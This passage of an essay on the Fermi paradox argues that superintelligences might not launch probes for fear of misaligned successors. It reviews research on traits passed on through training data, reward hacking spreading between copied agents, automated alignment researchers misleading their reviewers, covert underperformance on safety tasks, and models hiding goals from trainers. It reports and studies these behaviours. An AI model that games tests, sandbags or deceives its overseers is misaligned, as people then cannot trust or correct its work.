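Δ<sub>student</sub> · Δ<sub>teacher</sub> = η |*J*Δ<sub>teacher</sub>|²

The right-hand side is a square, so it can't be negative, and the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the two models had started with different parameters, each would have its own *J*, so the right-hand side would no longer be a square. Imitating the teacher's numbers could then move the student in an unrelated direction.

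Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a trait through ten generations of models. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to prefer owls and had it produce 30,000 number sequences. After discarding any output that contained words, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. Each copy then produced the numbers used to train the next. They ran three such chains and asked every model questions about its choice of animal. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer, their students in 56 per cent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21 per cent. The original model mentioned them in none of its 300 answers.

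The trait faded more slowly in the models' internal activity than in their answers. Vo and colleagues measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted in the direction that owl training had shifted the teachers'. By the tenth generation, the shift was still about 58 per cent of the teacher's, and a simple formula fitted to the decline predicts 45 per cent after a hundred generations. If the formula held for 10,000 generations, which is a very long extrapolation, about 27 per cent would remain.

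A quirk in a superintelligence could survive many generations of retraining even if inspectors had removed every visible sign of it from the training data. But a trait the superintelligence wanted to keep would also weaken with each generation, so teaching by example is a poor substitute for copying the file. Matching the student to the teacher would be harder for a small probe, because a smaller mind can't start with the same parameters as the original.

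Vo and colleagues also showed that a trait can be present without appearing in a test. They had trained all the students with the model's standard opening instruction in place. When they removed it, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but the internal measure remained positive on every question. The researchers then calculated how these students' internal activity differed from the original model's, and added that difference to the original model as it ran. At the strongest setting, it mentioned owls in 19 per cent of its answers, even without the opening instruction. A superintelligence that tested its probes only by their behaviour could therefore miss a trait that would reappear under other conditions. It would also have to examine their internal activity, and present methods for doing this work best when the inspector already knows what to look for.

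It isn't clear how general subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues argue that it is a side effect of LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of adjustable parameters to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when training could change all of the model's parameters. Vo and colleagues used LoRA throughout, studied one harmless trait, and chose two of their three chains because the teachers in them produced plenty of usable numbers.

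### Copies in company

The earlier calculations of copying errors mostly assumed that probes fail independently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) presents evidence that identical agents can instead lead one another to misbehave. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The rules forbade tricks such as writing a program that recognises the test and returns the expected answer, and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, about 80 per cent of them running the same OpenAI model.

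When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 per cent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when given that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

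Cheating spread even when a reviewer caught it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Over three rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings.

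A checksum would not have detected any of this, because the agents' parameters never changed. If probes behaved the same way, one deviant could make a whole group of faithful copies deviate too, and a majority vote among copies that had seen one another's answers would be much less reliable than the error-correction figures imply. Finnveden and colleagues' plan to consult several copies would work better if each copy had to answer before seeing the others' answers.

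But the agents' goals may not have changed either. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Resetting a probe's mind might therefore remove most of a bad influence, unless the reset copy reads the full history, as Menon and colleagues' models did.

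Susceptibility also varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this, but also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than a GPT model did. A superintelligence would have good reason to build probes that don't follow bad examples. Distance would also slow the spread of such examples, which could pass between copies around one star within hours but would take years to reach the next star.

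### AI systems that align other AI systems

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do alignment research themselves. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking and flattering agreement with users. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to reduce it in a small open model. The agents searched the literature, devised training methods and tried them, with about 30 minutes of computing time per attempt. They couldn't train the small model to imitate a stronger one.

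For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a benchmark from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap to a perfect 1. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero overall. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top methods also beat the untreated models on tests the agents had never seen. For the seven kinds on which experienced human researchers had submitted ideas, the best AI method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the AI, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

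One experiment was closer to successor alignment. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable by a standard index (158 against 156) and hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the model to an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released.

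An AI can improve the behaviour of a slightly stronger one, which supports the idea of a superintelligence building successors in small steps. But people chose the misbehaviour and supplied the measurements, so Sonnet 5 didn't have to work out what it wanted and pass that on. A superintelligence would also need to know how a probe will behave after centuries alone. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on problems that appear only in long tasks, because each experiment takes longer.

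The automated researchers sometimes cheated too. A monitor caught this in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. Covert underperformance is more worrying for anyone who wants to delegate this work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the model did this on safety research, and warns that a misaligned AI could use the same method to ensure that its successor is misaligned.

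Even an honest AI might make mistakes that nobody notices. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a chain in which each agent helps to align the next. They argue that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check, so the results could look convincing but contain serious errors. People would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned the next agent.

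Present models seem to be weak at one such task, judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements and score them again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident and one proposal had clearly won. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with the verdict 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 50 per cent, plus or minus about 5. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. But *TASTE* measures agreement with human experts, who could be wrong, so a low score doesn't prove that a model's judgement is bad.

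If a superintelligence had the same weakness, its probes would be more likely to turn deviant, but that wouldn't necessarily stop it from launching them. The deterrence argument assumes that the superintelligence recognizes the danger, so one that wrongly believed it had aligned its probes would still launch them.

### Salib's forecast so far

Salib predicted that AI progress would level off at about human ability, at least if AIs had any influence over it, because AIs would fear their own successors. That hasn't happened. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, draws on internal evidence from Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its main estimate, which is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with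 a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI.) Most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

OpenAI similarly judges that GPT-6.2 Astra helps its research as much as giving every researcher an additional, highly capable engineer would have in 2024. The LessWrong user ptd (2026) quotes the company's announcement in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*.

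AI systems are therefore doing much of the work that Salib expected them to avoid. This may be because they lack the lasting goals his argument requires. There is some evidence, though, that models can keep a goal and protect it. Arike and colleagues cite experiments in which models covertly pursued goals and hid them from people. In one case, researchers had not set out to give the model such a goal. But a model could protect its goal from its human trainers without considering what goals its successor will have.

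Another explanation is that these systems have little influence over whether the next model is built. Companies make that decision, and they train the present models to help. Salib's forecast was about AIs that can influence the outcome, so a fair test would need an AI that could stop the work and knew that it could. A superintelligence deciding whether to launch probes would be in that position.

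## What the empty sky can and cannot show

We would see no expansion anywhere in the sky if fear of deviant probes kept every superintelligence at home, or if there were no superintelligences. We can't tell which is true from the empty sky alone. The evidence that the sky is empty is also incomplete, because astronomers have looked for some kinds of alien machinery far more carefully than others.

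### Searches for waste heat

Nearly all the energy a civilisation uses ends up as heat. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that solar collectors surrounding a star would absorb its light and glow in the infrared. Astronomers call such a structure a Dyson sphere, and the swarm that Armstrong and Sandberg describe building from Mercury is an example. Early searches with the infrared satellites IRAS and ISO found no Dyson spheres, according to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*.

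In 2024, a search called Project Hephaistos checked about 5 million stars and found a few small red ones that seemed to give off too much infrared light. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, pointed the James Webb Space Telescope at two of them, candidates D and E. Each star's extra infrared came from a galaxy billions of light years behind it. Each galaxy appears only about one arcsecond (a 3,600th of a degree) from its star, and WISE, the satellite that supplied the original data, blurs together anything within 6 to 12 arcseconds at the relevant wavelengths.

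The 2024 search team had estimated that this would happen to about 12 stars in every million, the share with a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. They applied that rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths, which gives two or three false alarms. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy was shining behind them. Applied to all 5 million stars, the rate gives about 60 false alarms. Zackrisson and colleagues don't trust that figure either, since other checks would have removed many of the 60.

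*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) checked nine candidates against older images and radio data. Two showed significant contamination and five showed weaker signs of it, while D and another star, I, showed no obvious signs. Webb has since found the galaxy behind D, so the clean result for I is only weak evidence that it has a Dyson sphere.

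If probes built collectors around most of the stars in a galaxy, the galaxy would glow in the infrared. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) concluded that very few galaxies, if any, contain a civilisation using more than 40 per cent of its galaxy's starlight, unless all such civilisations avoid producing heat that the WISE space telescope can detect. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set upper limits on the waste heat from 19,617 galaxies. They treated all of a galaxy's infrared light as possible waste heat, although much of it comes from dust. Even so, the typical limit was only 2 to 3 per cent of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way.

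They then asked how common galaxies with much more waste heat could be. If a fraction *f* of galaxies had it, the chance of finding none in a sample of *N* would be

(1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>

which falls to 5 per cent when *f* is about 3/*N*. For the full sample, that is about one galaxy in 6,500.

This limit works best for expansions that stay inside one galaxy. In Kipping's model, a wave of probes that set out early at a tenth of the speed of light could have covered nearly a billion light years in every direction by now. Most of the galaxies that Huang and colleagues studied are within 400 million light years of us, so a single wave could have overrun all of them. The survey is therefore closer to one observation than to 19,617 independent ones when it is used to test for waves that cross between galaxies.

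The surveys are also weak evidence about superintelligences that stay at home. A superintelligence that is afraid to send probes to other stars could still surround its own star with collectors, which it could supervise from a few light minutes away. If 1,000 superintelligences in the Milky Way had done this, they would occupy one star in every 100 million, and a search of 5 million stars would have only about a 5 per cent chance of including one. Seen from another galaxy, the collectors' combined heat would be a hundred-millionth of the Milky Way's starlight, far below what the galaxy survey could detect.

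### The unsearched solar system

Probes could be much closer, in the Solar System itself. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu, 2011) concludes that a small alien probe would probably have gone unnoticed, because space is vast and people have searched so little of it. *The Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches* (2019) describes the completeness of such searches as "extremely low", even though existing instruments could carry out many that nobody has tried. *A glint in the eye* (2021) mentions some searches that found nothing at the Lagrange points, where a small object can keep its position relative to two larger ones.

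The Moon is the best-mapped place to look. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) reports that images from the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter have a resolution of half a metre and that maps of the asteroid belt are far coarser. The lunar images might show an abandoned factory, but would not show one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram machines.

Even a close look at an asteroid might not show whether a self-replicating probe had been there. Ellery examined the chemistry such a probe would need and found that most of its by-products, such as clays, also occur in nature, so they would be much weaker evidence than a piece of porcelain. An efficient probe would leave little waste and recycle old machines into new ones. Mining scars would be hard to recognise, since many asteroids are already piles of rubble.

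Ellery expects a probe to put its main factory on a moon, because materials are hard to handle in an asteroid's tiny gravity. A nuclear reactor built there from local ore could leave unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium, and people could test lunar soil for them. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) proposes searching lunar soil for microscopic grains of alien technology that drifted here through interstellar space. Such grains could reveal a civilisation that never sent a probe. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) suggests watching for flashes of sunlight from flat artificial surfaces beyond the orbits of most human satellites, which would cause false alarms.

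We can therefore rule out probes that turned the solar system into paperclips or into copies of themselves, but not a small probe that landed on an asteroid and stayed quiet.

### Why almost every superintelligence would have to stay

Suppose that *N* superintelligences arose near enough and early enough for us to notice their probes, and that each stays at home with probability *q*. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay is

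*q*<sup>*N*</sup>

If there are 1,000 superintelligences and each has a 0.99 chance of staying, the chance that all of them stay is about one in 23,000. For an even chance that they all stay, each one's chance of launching could be no more than about one in 1,400. With 100,000 superintelligences, the limit is about one in 144,000.

Turchin made a similar demand in the discussion of Raiden's post, saying that any real solution to the Fermi paradox must work in every case. Raiden answered that it only has to work often enough to keep our observations from being incredibly unlikely. Raiden is right in principle, but with thousands of superintelligences there is little practical difference between the two standards. With only ten, there is a 90 per cent chance of silence if each has a 0.99 chance of staying, but then the rarity of superintelligences explains much of the silence.

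Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, doubts that every advanced civilisation would refuse to expand. Like Brin, Ivliev expects that they won't all behave alike, and thinks a few might want backups at other stars. Ivliev writes the condition for making backups as

*pV* > *c*

where *V* is the value that a civilisation places on its long-term survival, *p* is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would end it if it had only one home, and *c* is the cost of the backups. The cost is tiny. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a star like the Sun gives off in about a tenth of a trillionth of a second.

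The formula leaves out any danger from the probes. If *d* is the chance over the same period that they destroy what they were meant to protect, the condition becomes

(*p* − *d*)*V* > *c*

The deterrence argument works only if, for practically every superintelligence, *d* is larger than *p* or so close to it that expanding isn't worthwhile. Ivliev accepts that uncontrolled replication is dangerous, but sees this as a reason to limit replication rather than to send nothing.

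### A shared obstacle

The numbers look very different if superintelligences stay at home for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that successor alignment is impossible for anyone, and that this would keep all of them at home. Suppose that otherwise each of 1,000 decides independently, as before. The chance of silence is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00004 ≈ 0.10004

This is more than 2,000 times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared obstacle. Mathematics is the same everywhere, so a theorem that ruled out loyal successors would apply to every civilization.

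But an impossibility theorem wouldn't physically stop anyone from launching probes. For the sky to stay silent, each superintelligence would have to discover that it couldn't trust its probes and care enough not to launch them. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of missing the problem or launching anyway, the chance that the shared obstacle would produce silence would fall from 10 per cent to about 0.0004 per cent. The theorem would also have to cover probes too simple to change their goals.

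An obstacle that works without anyone noticing it doesn't have this weakness. If Kowald's error catastrophe affected every possible probe, even a superintelligence that had never heard of it would launch machines that soon stopped reproducing. James Miller, another commenter on Raiden's post, thought the best candidate for the Great Filter was something that most species do and none fear. Miller's example was a universe in which, through some quirk of physics, building a radio destroys the planet. Deterrence, by contrast, depends on every superintelligence noticing the danger.

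### Deterrence against rarity

Other civilisations may be too rare for any to have produced a superintelligence that we could notice. Bayes' rule lets us compare this explanation with deterrence. We take the probability we gave each hypothesis before looking at the sky, multiply it by the chance of silence if that hypothesis is true, and scale the results to add up to 100 per cent. The starting probabilities in this table are invented, and "many" means 1,000 superintelligences.

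| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of silence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| None arose where we could notice it | 30% | 1 | 81% |
| Many arose, and a shared obstacle kept them all at home | 7% | 1 | 19% |
| Many arose, and each independently had a 0.99 chance of staying | 63% | 0.00004 | 0.007% |

The silence is evidence for deterrence by a shared obstacle, raising its probability from 7 to 19 per cent. But it raises the probability of rarity by the same factor, so rarity remains a little over four times as likely as deterrence. The silence leaves the odds between the two unchanged, whatever they were to begin with.

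The choice therefore depends on other evidence. Ivliev cites an argument by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord that we know too little about the origin of life to be surprised by an empty sky. As a toy example, suppose the galaxy has 10 billion suitable planets, and that the chance of a superintelligence arising on each is equally likely to be any power of ten from 1 down to 10<sup>−20</sup>. The average number of superintelligences is about 500 million, because the highest probabilities dominate it, yet there is nearly a 50 per cent chance that there are none.

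The timing of life on Earth may also favour rarity. Brandon Carter argued that if intelligence requires several very unlikely steps, it will usually appear near the end of a planet's habitable period. A commenter on Raiden's post estimates that evolution on Earth took about 75 per cent of the available time to produce intelligence. Deterrence gives no reason to expect such a late start, although one planet is a small sample. Grace's result counts in favour of deterrence, since the methods of reasoning she compared make steps still ahead of us look harder, and deterrence would be one of those steps.

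### Other explanations for the same sky

A third possibility is that AIs destroy themselves before they can spread. In Raiden's version, most powerful AIs are unstable, which leaves the question of why so many civilisations would build one. Raiden suggests that developers begin with systems that crash harmlessly and, while trying to make them stable, may pass through designs that are powerful enough to destroy a civilisation but not stable enough to survive. Most of the victims probably thought they had solved the problem when they switched the machine on. There might even be a complicated and persuasive proof, with a well-hidden flaw, that a certain design is safe. Such a proof could be a shared obstacle, because it could mislead civilisations everywhere.

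Turchin objected that some of the AI's makers would probably survive its collapse and could spread through space without it. To explain the empty sky, the hypothesis therefore needs both the makers and the AI to be destroyed. Garrett argues in The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact* that this could happen because AI improves much faster than a species can settle other planets. An accident could then destroy the biological civilisation and the AI while both were still on one planet.

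*Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* also considers AIs that destroy their makers and themselves, but favours the view that intelligence is rare. It considers an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers but uninterested in expanding implausible. Deterrence could explain both behaviours, since an AI that wanted to avoid rivals might kill its makers and then not expand, so as not to create new rivals elsewhere.

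A superintelligence might also stay at home because it has enough. Vallstrom's *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that evolution favours cooperation in AIs as it does in living things, and that cooperation becomes more useful as a society grows safer and richer. Extra resources bring smaller and smaller benefits, so a wealthy society may see little point in taking over a galaxy.

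This pressure could affect many civilisations alike, but it acts on populations, and a superintelligence that has eliminated its rivals may have nobody left to cooperate or compete with. Diminishing returns can still leave some benefit from expansion, and launching a probe takes almost no resources. Diminishing returns explain the silence more easily when combined with deterrence, because even a small fear of deviant probes would keep a superintelligence at home if it had little to gain by expanding.

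Sergey Popov offers another reason for restraint, which Ivliev discusses at length. Popov expects civilisations to hand their most complicated decisions over to AI, and thinks a rational AI would reject expansion if the main motives for expanding were prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees that AI might reject empires, but thinks it would still approve small probes carrying archives, seeds and instruments.

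Ivliev's own "quiet expansion filter" combines two claims. The first is that almost no civilisation reaches the stage at which AI can run and extend an industry in space without help, which is why nobody has arrived here. The second is that any civilisation that does reach it will expand, but quietly, using small, low-power probes that stay dormant for long periods. In Ivliev's example, a civilisation sends one probe a year for 10,000 years, and each successful probe builds two or three more. After a few million years there are between a million and a billion probes. The builders limit replication through local inspections and keep the authority to shut down every probe.

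Those limits only work if the probes are trustworthy, because a deviant probe might skip its inspections or ignore an order to shut down. Quiet expansion therefore requires solving successor alignment at least partly, so that probes obey the rules about when to stop. We might expect this kind of expansion from a superintelligence that was worried about its probes, but not enough to stay at home.

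Hanson's grabby aliens do expand aggressively, but we may not see them until shortly before they arrive. If a civilisation starts to expand at distance *D* and its front moves at speed *v*, we can watch it coming for

*D*/*v* − *D*/*c*

where *c* is the speed of light. (This ignores the expansion of the universe.) From a billion light years away, a front moving at a tenth of the speed of light would be visible for 9 billion years before it reached us. At half the speed of light it would be visible for a billion years, and at 99 per cent for only about 10 million. Once such a front arrives, it prevents new civilisations like ours from arising in the region it covers. Anyone who looks up and wonders about the silence must therefore live somewhere that no front has reached yet.

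Coacher, commenting on Raiden's post, described a more violent version in which every AI expands at almost the speed of light and kills everyone it reaches. This would answer the visibility objection, which assumes we would see a hostile AI before it got here. Turchin replied that we should then expect to find ourselves surprisingly early in the history of the universe, and Hanson thinks we do. A few grabby civilisations could also exist alongside many deterred ones, as long as the grabby ones are far enough away.

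### Which observations would separate them

Each of these findings would favour one of the alternatives over deterrence:

| Alternative | Finding |
|---|---|
| Rarity | No trace of life on a large number of habitable planets |
| Unstable AIs | Ruins of several civilisations that collapsed soon after building advanced computers |
| Diminishing returns | A small group of neighbouring stars with modest energy use, which stopped spreading long ago |
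| Quiet expansion | A small alien probe in the solar system |
| Grabby aliens | A huge region in which nearly every galaxy gives off waste heat |

Finding life on Mars that began independently of life on Earth would instead suggest that life starts easily, so more of the Great Filter would have to come later. This would support deterrence, but also every other explanation that puts the obstacle after the origin of life.

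The clearest sign of a superintelligence that stays at home would be a very old Dyson sphere with untouched stars around it. A civilisation able to build one could probably reach neighbouring stars, so it must have had a reason not to, though that reason might be contentment rather than fear. A captured probe would prove that somebody had launched, but it could reveal more about its builders' motives. If it carried a generation counter, or a second mind whose only job was to watch the first, its builders had probably worried about losing control of it.

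Finding a lone Dyson sphere would take a much larger search. If the Milky Way has 1,000 of them, astronomers would need to check about 100 million stars to expect to find one, which is twenty times as many as Project Hephaistos examined. They would also need a better way to rule out background galaxies. Zackrisson and colleagues suggest checking early on whether the infrared light comes from a slightly different position than the star's visible light, but this test missed the galaxy behind candidate D. Sharper infrared surveys would help, but the proposed telescopes that might carry them out would not launch until the 2030s.
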